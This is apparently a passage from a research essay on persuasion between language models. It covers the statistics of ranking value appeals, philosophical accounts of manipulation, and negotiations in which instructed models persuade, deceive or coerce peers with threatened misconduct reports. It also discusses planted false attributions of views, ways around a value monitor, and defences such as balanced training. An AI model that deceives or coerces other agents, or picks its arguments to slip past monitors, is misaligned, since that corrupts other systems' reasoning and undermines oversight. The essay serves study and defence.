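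The 48 values in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's list form 1,128 pairs (48 × 47 / 2). If all 48 were equally persuasive, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would produce about 56 false differences. Dividing the threshold by 1,128 (the Bonferroni correction) prevents this but raises the number of trials needed to about 4,250 per value, or 204,000 in all. Holm's procedure is a less strict correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pairwise comparison, not only those a researcher chooses to report.

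Grouping related values reduces the number of trials needed. Eight groups allow only 28 comparisons and need about 2,750 trials per group, or 22,000 in total. But a group average can hide differences within the group. If privacy and personal boundaries share a group, the result can't show which of them persuades.

These figures assume independent trials. Running the same dispute again shows more precisely how Model B responds to that dispute, but it reveals nothing about how Model B would respond to others. Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty when the same questions serve for both sides of a comparison:

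n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(v)/K + σ²(w)/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of disputes, K is the number of runs per dispute for each value, and δ is the difference to detect. σ² is the chance variation between runs of the same dispute, whose effect shrinks as K grows. ω² measures how much one value's advantage over the other varies between disputes, and more runs per dispute can't reduce it.

The table applies the formula to the comparison of 30% with 35%. It assumes that ω² is 0.02, so one value's advantage typically differs by about 14 points from one dispute to another.

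| Runs per dispute for each value | Disputes needed | Trials per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 5 | 275 | 1,375 |
| 10 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 84 | 4,200 |

Repeating runs lets the researcher prepare arguments for fewer disputes, but each repeated run adds less information than a new dispute. With 50 runs per dispute, three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of disputes.

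If the researcher can read the receiver's probability for each verdict, they can calculate the adoption margin without repeated runs. About 63 disputes would then be enough in this example. But this works only when a model gives its verdict before any written reasoning, and many current models reason first.

A realistic experiment might use eight groups of values, 550 disputes and five runs of each combination, which makes 22,000 trials per receiver. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran more than 30,000 debates, most of them with several messages, so the number of trials is manageable. Preparing the arguments is harder, because writing two versions of each argument for 550 disputes and eight groups requires 8,800 texts, and more if receivers start from different verdicts.

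Blumenau and Lauderdale tested 336 arguments, but each appeared in only about 79 comparisons, too few to rank the arguments reliably one by one. They therefore used partial pooling, which makes better use of limited data. Their model treats an argument's strength as the sum of three parts: a starting level for its side of the issue, the average for its kind of appeal, and its own deviation. The model estimates how much the kinds of appeal differ and pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

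Suppose the true effects of different values have a standard deviation of 5 points, and an experiment estimates that honesty's effect is 10 points above the average. If the standard error is 5 points, partial pooling halves that estimate to 10 × 25 / (25 + 25) = 5. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the estimate falls only to 8. Because partial pooling shrinks noisier estimates more, a rarely tested value is less likely to top the ranking by luck.

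Even so, the ranking may have no clear winner. Blumenau and Lauderdale found only modest average differences between most kinds of appeal. Appeals to expertise ranked first, but the probability that they were the strongest kind was only 53%. Arguments of the same kind differed much more in strength. Comparisons with other countries, for example, were among the strongest arguments on some issues and among the weakest on others. If values behave the same way in models, saying that their effect depends on the dispute may be a better answer than any ranking.

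Differences between receivers are harder to measure than averages. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) planned 100 runs per condition for each scenario and pair of models. They calculated that the smallest effect they could detect would be 2 percentage points across all pairs in three settings, but 13 to 25 points for a single pair in a single setting. An experiment that can rank values on average may therefore be too small to rank them for each receiver.

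### When the speaker writes its own argument

The design uses prepared arguments, so the researcher knows which value each one contains. If a model writes its own messages, the researcher can only tell it which value to use, and it may not comply. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasise empathy, about half of GPT-4.1's messages to Claude still didn't mention it, and about a quarter would have mentioned it anyway.

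Telling a speaker to use an appeal therefore has a different effect from the appeal itself. Smith and colleagues faced the same problem when they instructed models to influence others in particular ways, and they used three estimators.

To estimate the effect of assignment, researchers compare all runs in which the speaker received the instruction with all runs in which it did not. This comparison is sound because the researchers decide which speakers receive the instruction, but it measures the effect of the instruction, not of the appeal.

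The effect conditional on attempt uses only the runs in which an instructed speaker made the appeal, and compares them with uninstructed runs in which the speaker didn't. This seems closer to the question, but it loses the benefit of random assignment, because a speaker told to appeal to boundaries may do so mainly in disputes where that appeal fits. The choice of runs can change the estimate a great deal. When Smith and colleagues kept only the runs that met their criteria, their estimate for one of the three kinds of influence they studied rose from 5.6 to 15.0 percentage points.

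The complier average causal effect uses every run. It applies to the compliers, which are the cases where the speaker makes the appeal only because of the instruction:

effect of the appeal = effect of the instruction on verdicts / effect of the instruction on use of the appeal

An instruction raised GPT-4.1's use of empathy by 23 percentage points. If the same instruction also raised the receiver's rate of adoption by 2.3 points, the estimated effect of appealing to empathy would be 2.3 / 0.23 = 10 points.

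The calculation assumes that the instruction never causes a speaker to drop an appeal it would otherwise have made, and that the instruction affects the receiver only through the appeal. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model told to emphasise empathy may also write more warmly or at greater length. It clearly fails in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, because the receiver got the same instruction as the speaker.

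Smith and colleagues found signs of this failure in their data. Receivers changed their decisions more often than in the baseline even when an instructed speaker had not attempted the assigned kind of influence. This was probably in part because instructed runs continued after a refusal, while baseline runs stopped at the first decision, so receivers in the instructed runs had more chances to change their decisions. An experiment on values should allow the same number of turns in every condition.

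Weak compliance also means the experiment needs many more trials. If an instruction raises the use of an appeal by only 23 points, and the appeal itself has a 5-point effect, the instruction's effect is only about 1.15 points. Detecting that from a starting rate of 30% would take about 25,000 independent trials per condition instead of 1,370. Prepared arguments avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to start with them.

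### Can a researcher change the value and nothing else?

A researcher can assign a text at random but can't assign a value by itself. The 2018 paper *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* explains that isolating one feature requires assuming that any other features that affect readers are unrelated to that one.

That assumption is unlikely to hold for values. An argument from personal boundaries tends to mention rights and use firm language, while an argument from family bonds tends to be warmer. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the isolated effect of a feature, with everything else kept the same, from its natural effect, which includes whatever normally comes with the feature. The paper's example is optimism, which nearly always occurs with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what optimism without that emotion would mean.

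Researchers could measure the effect of appeals as they are normally written, counting the warm tone of an appeal to family as part of the appeal. That is enough to predict which appeals will change verdicts. To claim that the value itself is responsible, they would need to test appeals to boundaries in a warm tone and appeals to family in a firm one. Some of these might be less persuasive because they sound strange.

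Statistical adjustment helps only partly. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) uses the internal representation of the model that generated a text to summarise and adjust for the text's other features. But a detailed representation also contains the feature under study, and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that a sufficiently expressive one will predict that feature perfectly. There would then be no texts that differ only in their value, and so nothing to compare.

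Argument quality is the hardest feature to hold constant. An argument from boundaries may persuade because the receiver cares about boundaries or because the argument fits the case well. Matching arguments by rated strength is meant to rule out the second explanation, but it can also remove the effect the researcher wants to measure, because rated strength is partly a measure of persuasion. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that arguments people rated as more persuasive changed other people's opinions more. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher when strong arguments in favour were paired with weak ones against than when the pairing was reversed.

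Suppose a judge rates an argument from boundaries 6 out of 7 and an equally well-made argument from family only 5, because it gives boundaries more weight. The researcher weakens the first argument until it also scores 5. If Model B shares the judge's preference, the two arguments may now persuade it equally often, and the experiment will suggest that the choice of value makes no difference.

A model used as a judge may well share the debaters' preferences. In Wang and Koch's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the arguments and served as one of the receivers. Using several judges, including people and models from other developers, would show how much the ratings depend on the judge. However, models trained on similar text could still share a preference.

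It might also help to have the judge assume that the value matters and rate only how well the argument gets from that value to the verdict. An argument from boundaries would then lose points for failing to explain why living together crosses a boundary, but not because the judge cares more about family. The researcher should report the results with and without matching, since a large difference would mean that the ranking depends on how the judge defines strength.

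### From one message to a free debate

In a free debate, models choose their values, combine several in one message and answer objections. A value that works well alone may add little when combined with another, or may fail once the opponent responds to it. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's follow-up, the differences they had measured between single arguments also predicted the effects of paragraphs that combined two or three, which gives some reason to expect that results for single values will hold when values are combined. They didn't test whether particular appeals work better together.

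An experiment with a single message may capture much of the change in what a model says, but it could miss slower effects on behaviour. Geng and colleagues gave the persuader between two and ten rounds. Most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions came early, while the actions they chose in separate tasks kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

The researcher could test this in a second stage, where speakers write their own arguments over several rounds and are each told to use a randomly chosen value. Such a test needs more debates when speakers follow the instruction only weakly, so it would make sense to include only the few values that differed most in the first stage.

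The first stage could also compare how often receivers inherit each value with how often an appeal to that value changes their verdict. This would test whether the values that receivers inherit predict which appeals persuade them.

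## When does persuasion between models become manipulation?

An experiment that ranked values by how many verdicts they change would also tell a speaker which value to mention when it wants to win. Whether using that knowledge is manipulation depends on what the word means, and philosophers disagree about that. Smith and colleagues don't make manipulation one of their main categories. They sort deliberate influence between models by how it changes the receiver's decision:

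- Persuasion gives the receiver information, arguments or framings that it takes into its own reasoning, so that it comes to prefer what the speaker wants.
- Deception gives the receiver false information, so that it decides on wrong premises.
- Coercion threatens or imposes costs, so that the receiver complies to avoid them. A model may not experience harm, but it depends on tools, on completing its task and on how others rate its performance, and a speaker can threaten any of these.

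Researchers who study people often ask whether a person notices the influence and how much control they keep over their decision. Smith and colleagues do not apply these tests to models because doing so would require assumptions about awareness and autonomy that nobody can yet check.

### One argument, three ways to use it

In the case of the brother who asks to move in, suppose Model A tries to persuade Model B to stop blaming the narrator. Model A appeals to family bonds, arguing that brothers often get on better when they live apart, so refusing can protect the relationship.

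| Message | What Model A does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere appeal | Uses the argument because it is a good reason for the verdict | Persuasion |
| Targeted appeal | Sends the same words, but only because Model B has often changed its verdict after appeals to family | Persuasion |
| Invented fact | Adds that the parents have offered the brother a room, which the post doesn't mention | Deception |

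If Model A threatened to report Model B for misconduct unless it changed its verdict, that would be coercion.

The sincere and the targeted appeal fall into the same category because Model B receives identical words and can reason about them in the same way. Smith and colleagues include manipulation among the techniques a persuader may use, so the targeted appeal could still be harmful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which concerns influence on people, defines these terms differently. It treats manipulation as persuasion that compromises the target's reasoning, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Under these definitions, the invented fact would count as persuasion, manipulation and deception. Two studies can therefore report different rates of "persuasion" for the same messages.

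### Is the targeted appeal manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the competing accounts of manipulation. Four of them are most relevant to the targeted appeal.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | The targeted appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | The target adopts a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason | Manipulative only if the family argument is a bad reason |
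| Bypassed reasoning | The influence works without the target's deliberation | Not manipulative if Model B weighs the argument |
| Hidden influence or aims | The target doesn't know how it is being influenced, or to what end | Manipulative if Model B can't tell why Model A chose the argument |
| Disregard for reasons | The speaker ignores whether its method reveals good reasons | Manipulative if Model A would have sent a bad argument just as readily |

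Each account of manipulation has trouble with familiar cases. Nagging and peer pressure are usually called manipulative, but they are rarely hidden, needn't involve a false belief, and don't stop people from deliberating. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the definition is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition can cover every case.

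The proposed experiment could compare messages that only mention family bonds with messages that use them as reasons in an argument, to check whether an appeal bypasses a model's reasoning.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and sometimes a good reason is the most effective. In Gorin's example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that she would lose if she campaigned on it. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for these positions persuasively, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin holds that she manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were the right ones.

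The targeted appeal resembles the candidate's campaign because Model A also chooses its reasons by how well they persuade. But the candidate plays down her main aim, whereas Model A argues openly for Model B to change its verdict. Someone could therefore agree with Gorin about the candidate and still deny that Model A manipulates Model B.

The account based on disregard for reasons, which the encyclopedia credits to Michael Klenk, handles this difference better because it doesn't require a hidden aim. It also allows a speaker with several good reasons to choose the one its listener will understand most easily. Such a choice becomes objectionable when the speaker would have made the same appeal whether or not it was a good reason, because the most effective appeal in the next dispute may be a bad one.

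It is hard to tell what a language model aims at or disregards. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes that a model's behaviour can be manipulative without intent, as long as the model's objective encourages it and it isn't just an error. Researchers could test for this by varying what a speaker knows about the receiver's past changes of verdict and, separately, how well the appeal to family fits the dispute. If the speaker's choice of argument depends on the receiver's record but not on the fit, the speaker is selecting reasons for their effect. No published study appears to have run this test on value appeals.

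### Negotiations between peers

Smith and colleagues tested all three kinds of influence in negotiations between two AI assistants, which had to agree on a time for a one-hour meeting between their team leaders. The leaders had equal rank, and each assistant saw only its own leader's calendar. Each leader was busy at the other's preferred hour, but both were free at one of the eight possible hours. For example, in one of the 50 pairs of calendars, one leader wanted 11:00, the other wanted 13:00, and both were free at 9:00.

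In the baseline runs, both assistants were told to represent their leader's preferences accurately. In the other runs, one assistant, the influencer, was told to secure its preferred hour by persuasion, deception or coercion. It scored 1 for that hour, 0.5 for another hour that suited its leader, and 0 for an unsuitable hour or no meeting.

| Influencer's instructions | Won its preferred hour | No meeting agreed | Average score |
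|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The influencer got its preferred hour far more often through persuasion than through fair negotiation, but the failed deals cancelled the gain. In every failed negotiation, the influencer held out for that hour to the end. It had instructions to do so unless something "genuinely changes the picture", so the failures partly reflect those instructions. An influencer that was free to accept a compromise might have scored higher.

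The deceivers, like the persuaders, were told to hold out, so comparing these two groups is more informative. Permission to lie nearly doubled the share of runs in which the influencer won its hour. The coercers could threaten a bad review or a misconduct report, but their results are less comparable because they weren't allowed to concede and a configuration error ended their negotiations after eight messages instead of twelve.

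The results also depended on which model was the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the influencer's preferred hour in only 1% of persuasion runs, and in 94% it offered an hour that suited both sides. Under deception it accepted the influencer's hour in 53% of runs. A model can therefore resist almost all persuasion and still be easy to deceive. Sonnet couldn't check the lies because it had no access to the other calendar. Models that debate a Reddit dispute all read the same post, so they could notice when a claim, such as the parents offering a room, doesn't appear in it.

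Smith and colleagues also found that models could get reviewing models to approve proposals they should have rejected. Deception was the most effective method, and runs meant to test honest persuasion often contained false claims. The researchers instructed the models to influence others, so the results show what models can do but not how often they would try it unprompted.

### What a ranking of values would add

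In a hypothetical example, half of all receivers change their verdict after 40% of appeals to family and 25% of appeals to personal boundaries, and the rates are swapped for the other half. A speaker that always appeals to boundaries succeeds in 32.5% of disputes. A speaker that chooses the more effective appeal for each receiver succeeds in 40%, which is 75 more changed verdicts in every 1,000 disputes. This advantage grows with the differences between receivers and disappears if all values work equally well on each receiver.

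A speaker might gain this advantage without any published ranking. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one. The trained model also became better at persuading Mistral and Qwen models that weren't used in its training, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time. The paper attributes the improvement to better choices about how to present information, so the result isn't evidence that the model learned which values to invoke.

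A ranking of values by persuasiveness would be least useful to developers who can already train a persuasive model this way. It would be more useful to someone who can only write a prompt, because they could list the most effective values in it. It would also help defenders decide which appeals to test their models against.

The size of this risk is unknown. Nobody appears to have given one group of speakers a ranking of effective values, withheld it from another, and compared how many verdicts each group changed. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, instructions to appeal to the receiver's values had no consistent advantage over other techniques. It is also unclear whether a ranking measured on one model would hold for its successor.

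### Views falsely presented as a model's own

A speaker can also mislead a model about what the model said earlier. Models often adopt a view more readily when a message presents it as their own previous answer, as the evidence on source attribution showed. Wang and Koch then tested whether models would keep the views they had adopted after hearing a counterargument. They presented the dilemma again, restated the adopted view and argued for the answer the model had originally preferred.

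In seven of the eight models, between 26% and 47% of the planted views survived. In Qwen-2.5, an older and smaller model, 86% did. These figures also include views that weren't presented as the model's own, and in GPT-4o, views survived at almost the same rate whatever source they were attributed to. Falsely presenting a view as the model's own seems to make the model more likely to adopt it, without making the view harder to dislodge afterwards.

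Wang and Koch compare the result to how people defend positions they have committed to. But the challenge came in a separate call that repeated the planted view, so some models may have been responding to the repetition rather than to an earlier commitment. The test also included only cases in which the model had already adopted the planted view, and newer models adopted it much less often.

A false label of this kind is deception under Smith and colleagues' definition, even if the view itself is reasonable. Developers could make such labels harder to use by storing each model's earlier answers where other models can't alter them, and by marking clearly who wrote each message. These measures wouldn't stop a targeted appeal, because it contains nothing false.

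### Why resistance alone is the wrong target

Smith and colleagues expect persuasion to be the hardest kind of influence to guard against, because models also need it to correct each other. If the post says that the narrator's lease forbids long-term guests and Model B has overlooked this, Model B should change its verdict when Model A points it out, but a model trained never to yield would not.

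*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) measures this drawback and develops a three-step method to avoid it, called Persuasion-Balanced Training.

1. Two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, for example one that accepts its peer's answer and one that resists it. The alternatives produce a branching tree of possible conversations.
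2. Each reply y earns a point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies y′ that directly follow it: s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′).
3. The researchers compare alternative replies to the same message and train a model to prefer the one with the higher score. They use equal numbers of examples in which it should accept and in which it should resist.

Suppose a model's peer wrongly answers that Paul McCartney recorded three James Bond themes. The model's reply scores 3 if it defends the correct answer, Shirley Bassey, and leads to two more correct replies. If the model accepts the peer's answer instead, the conversation ends and the reply scores 0.

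The researchers then tested the models on new conversations. A peer argued against a correct answer in half of the conversations and corrected a wrong answer in the other half. The results for Llama-3.1-70B follow.

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| To accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| To resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
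| To do both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model to resist persuasion left it almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its correct answers, probably because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions. In the 8-billion-parameter version, however, resistance training raised the share of correct answers kept from 27% to 55%, but cut the share of corrections accepted from 59% to 19%.

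A test that contains only harmful persuasion would miss this damage, because the resistant model scores best on it. On a set of arguments for false claims, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model adopted the misinformation in 60.8% of cases, the balanced version in 22.7% and the resistant version in 15.1%.

When the large model worked with a weaker partner, balanced training also raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made it depend much less on which model spoke first.

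### Influence that helps and influence that harms

Hao and colleagues tried a defence that needs no new training. They used information from the first round, before any peer had influenced the model, to predict which answers would change to match a peer's. They then told the model to think independently in the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk.

In those cases, harmful adoption (from a correct answer to a wrong one) fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1. Switches from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the experiment detected no gain. The predictions were useful for identifying models that were likely to follow a peer, but not for telling whether following would help them.

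The same kind of instruction worked when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to apply it only in cases where the model had started with the correct answer and had kept it when no peer was present. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points in the highest-risk fifth of these cases. A deployed system wouldn't have the answer key, so it would need another way to check answers.

Other researchers have tried using a peer's track record as that check. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) simulated quiz contests in which models saw how reliable their peers had been, then tested prompting, training on examples and reinforcement learning as defences. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) similarly aims to help models take in useful contributions while filtering out errors and attacks. Disputes about fault offer no comparable record of which peers have been reliable.

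Persuasion-Balanced Training is also hard to apply to such disputes, because its scores depend on correct answers. The trained model switched mainly when it already gave the peer's answer a high probability and its own a low one. These two probabilities alone predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. This is sensible for trivia, since the more probable answer is more often correct. In a moral dispute, a verdict may be more probable only because the model tends to give it. A model that usually blames the other party would then switch to that verdict or keep it, however good the arguments against it were.

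### Monitoring values

Developers could instead monitor the values that shift most under peer influence and flag conversations in which a model's endorsement of them changes sharply. Liu and colleagues' susceptibility estimates are an uncertain starting point. They measure endorsement, so a monitor built on them could miss an appeal that changes the model's verdict without changing its values.

The monitor would also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 appeals to a monitored value are manipulative, and the monitor flags 80% of these along with 10% of the legitimate ones. It would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so blocking every flagged message would remove more than twice as many legitimate arguments as manipulative ones. A speaker could also avoid the monitor by appealing to a value it doesn't track.

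The speaker's behaviour may be better to monitor. If a model argues for the same verdict in the same dispute but appeals to family with one receiver and to autonomy with another, it may be choosing reasons for their effect on the receiver. It may also just be answering different objections, so someone would still have to read the messages to tell which.

### Training without a correct verdict

Even when a dispute has no correct verdict, some responses to a message are clearly better than others. Model B shouldn't change its verdict because of a fact the post doesn't contain, a false label on an earlier answer, or filler text of the same length as an argument. It should at least reconsider when a peer points out something in the post that it had missed. Researchers could build training examples from both kinds of message and balance them as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, so that the model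 learns to accept persuasion as well as resist it.

This method would take more work than scoring trivia answers, because people would have to check what each post says and which details matter to the verdict. It would also do little to address the targeted appeal. Model B receives the same words whether or not Model A is sincere, so training on the message alone can't teach it to tell whether Model A is sincere. Model B can at most learn to give the family argument the weight it deserves in that dispute, which would also reduce what Model A gains from the targeted appeal.

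## What does agreement between models after debate show?

When models in the Reddit debates disagreed at first but later reached the same verdict, the values in their explanations also became more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured value similarity, the share of all cited values that two explanations have in common. It rose by 30% to 60% in debates that ended in consensus and by 6% to 17% in those that didn't.

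| Pairing | Consensus reached: first round → last round | No consensus: first round → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.345 → 0.453 | 0.286 → 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.268 → 0.431 | 0.269 → 0.305 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.274 → 0.418 | 0.229 → 0.270 |

If each model cites five values, a rise from 0.27 to 0.43 means that they share about three values instead of two.

### Why values and verdicts converge together

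At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Shared values led to the agreement. In the case of the brother who asks to move in, Model A convinces Model B that personal boundaries matter, and Model B therefore stops blaming the narrator.
- The agreement led to shared justifications. Model B changes its verdict for another reason, such as instability, and then cites personal boundaries because explanations of that verdict usually do.
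- The dispute made both easy. Some posts support one verdict and a few obvious values, so any two models that think about them for long enough will end up close together.

The published averages fit well with the explanation that models cite similar values when they justify the same verdict. A debate stops once the models agree, so each debate that reaches agreement contributes one round of agreement to the average. This lets us calculate the similarity between models that agreed in round 1, before reading each other's answers, as about 0.50 for Claude and GPT, 0.45 for Claude and Gemini, and 0.42 for GPT and Gemini. The models that agreed only after debating scored 0.45, 0.43 and 0.42. Their values were therefore no more similar than those of models that agreed from the start, so an exchange of values isn't needed to explain the rise in similarity. The comparison is imperfect because disputes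 that produce immediate agreement may be simpler.

There is also some sign that agreement depends on the dispute itself. Claude and GPT cited more similar values at the start of debates that later reached consensus than at the start of those that did not (0.345 against 0.286), and so did GPT and Gemini. Claude and Gemini did not, although their similarity rose the most.

Timing could help separate the explanations. If shared values lead to agreement, Model B should start citing personal boundaries while it still blames the narrator. If justifications follow the verdict, both should change in the same message. Existing transcripts of longer debates would allow this check, but nobody appears to have published it. A stance-only condition, in which the models see each other's verdicts but not each other's values, would show whether similarity rises just as much. To test the role of the dispute,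 researchers could run the same debate many times and compare the runs that end in consensus with those that don't, since the dispute couldn't explain any difference between them.

### The same answer for different reasons

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) compared models that agreed on an answer before debate with models that agreed after it. Three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answered 999 medical questions, read each other's responses and answered again. For the copies that shared the majority answer, the researchers split each explanation into steps and matched every step to the closest step in the other explanation.

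After the debate, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one set of questions and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. But the steps also became slightly less similar in meaning, with similarity scores falling from 0.801 to 0.787 and from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. In their example, three models all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works.

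It is uncertain whether debate reduced contradictions. The researchers excluded the questions on which no majority emerged after the debate, about 15% of the total. When they counted these as complete contradictions, debate appeared to produce more contradictions than independent answering did.

The medical result is compatible with the Reddit one. The Reddit models moved from different verdicts to the same verdict, which by itself brings their explanations closer. The medical models already shared an answer before the debate, and debating did not bring their reasons closer.

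The models did align when Wang and Yang instructed them differently, telling them to make one specific claim at a time, name the medical fact behind it, and state whether they agreed with a particular claim by a peer. Similarity then rose during the debate from about 0.84 to 0.91 on both sets of questions. Part of the high score came from the new format, which had already raised similarity from 0.80 to 0.84 before the models read each other's responses.

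### Shared errors

Testing models on questions with known answers shows how often their consensus is wrong. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, all three copies of a model gave the same wrong answer more often after three rounds of debate than after the matched self-reflection control. The difference was 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. On moral questions with a reference answer, the share of unanimous wrong answers rose from 6.1% to 9.7% for Qwen and from 5.4% to 12.8% for Llama.

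Debate improved accuracy only slightly. For Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after debate was right 1.2 percentage points more often than a simple vote on the first answers. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Debate mostly spread the view that already had more support. When two of the three copies agreed at first and the debate ended unanimously, the final answer was the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases.

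Hao and colleagues also found no advantage of debate over self-reflection. A majority vote among five copies of GPT-4o was right on 76.22% of 4,900 questions after the first round, and on 77.35% after either self-reflection or a full debate. Debate used 57% more tokens. The majority was right after debate but wrong after self-reflection on 107 questions, and the reverse was true on another 107.

Individual answers did improve on the questions that divided the five copies, with 45.87% correct after a full debate compared with 42.17% after self-reflection. Such gains may not change the result of a majority vote. If one of five copies is right and a second switches to its answer, the number of correct answers doubles, but the majority is still wrong.

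### How many independent opinions are left?

A vote corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* measures this with the effective number of independent voters:

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' correctness on the same question. It is 0 if knowing that one model is right doesn't help predict whether the others are, and 1 if all three are always right or wrong together. The formula sets n_eff to the number of independent votes whose average has the same variance as the average of three votes with correlation ρ.

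Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. On half the questions they answer independently, and on the other half two of them copy the third. The correlation is then 0.5, and n_eff = 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5. The table compares this case with full independence and constant copying.

| | Independent | Copying half the time | Always copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
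| Effective voters | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| All three are wrong | 2.7% | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 92.7% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

The last row matters most to someone who sees only the result. A unanimous answer from three models is right about 93% of the time if they answer independently, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single model, if they always copy.

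On questions where the real models had disagreed at first, three models were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Even separate copies count as fewer than three independent voters because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The number would also fall if every model adopted the best available answer, so a low number isn't always a sign of harm. But it does make counting votes after a debate almost pointless. Nobody can calculate ρ for the Reddit disputes, because no verdict counts as correct, but copying has a similar effect there. If Model B merely follows Model A, their agreement represents one judgment.

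### When debate corrects errors

Debate can help when a peer has the correct answer. In Hao and colleagues' full debates, models that started wrong and had at least one correct peer adopted the right answer in 40.4% of cases, while models that started right adopted a wrong answer in 32.1%. These rates are adjusted for how many peers supported the model's first answer.

Among the wrong answers that survived self-reflection, 49.2% came from models with no correct peer. Models were much more likely to answer correctly when more of their peers were correct. When the researchers controlled the answers of four peers, the model that received them was right in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

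*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) reports larger gains from debate between two different models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. The models debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student's score would have been lower without coffee. Accuracy rose from 84.16% to 89.41% for Qwen3 and from 78.03% to 87.45% for DeepSeek-R1. When the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong.

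The two models probably made different mistakes more often than copies of one model would, and a peer can point out a flaw in a causal calculation. But the study had no condition in which a model reconsidered alone, so extra reasoning may explain part of the gain. The models were also about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones, and usually became more confident after being persuaded, so high confidence in a consensus is weak evidence that it is right.

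### Instructions to agree or to win

How often models reach consensus also depends on the prompt. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested both the balanced prompt, which gave consensus and correctness equal weight, and an adversarial prompt, which told models to prioritize convincing their opponent. The table shows the share of all disputes that ended without agreement.

| Pairing | Original prompt | Balanced | Adversarial |
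|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The adversarial prompt increased disagreement in every pair. The balanced prompt reduced disagreement by more than half for GPT and Gemini and by a third for Claude and GPT. It left disagreement roughly unchanged for Claude and Gemini, where the small increase could be chance. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures show that consensus rose under the balanced prompt in two of the three pairs, although they write that it did not.

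GPT and Gemini thus agreed on about 100 more disputes out of 1,000, even though the posts were the same. Readers can tell little about how contestable the disputes were from a consensus rate unless they also know the instructions that produced it. However, removing all the goals from the instructions, including the warning not to switch just for consensus, did not affect how often the models changed their verdicts.

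### Conventions in large populations

Models can also come to agree on questions that have no correct answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two randomly selected copies each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, and the prompt never mentioned a wider group. The whole population still settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

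Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first game. The researchers traced how this bias arose in a version with two letters. A copy of the model almost always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. By the third game, small asymmetries in how the model responded to its memories favoured one letter, and further matches reinforced it.

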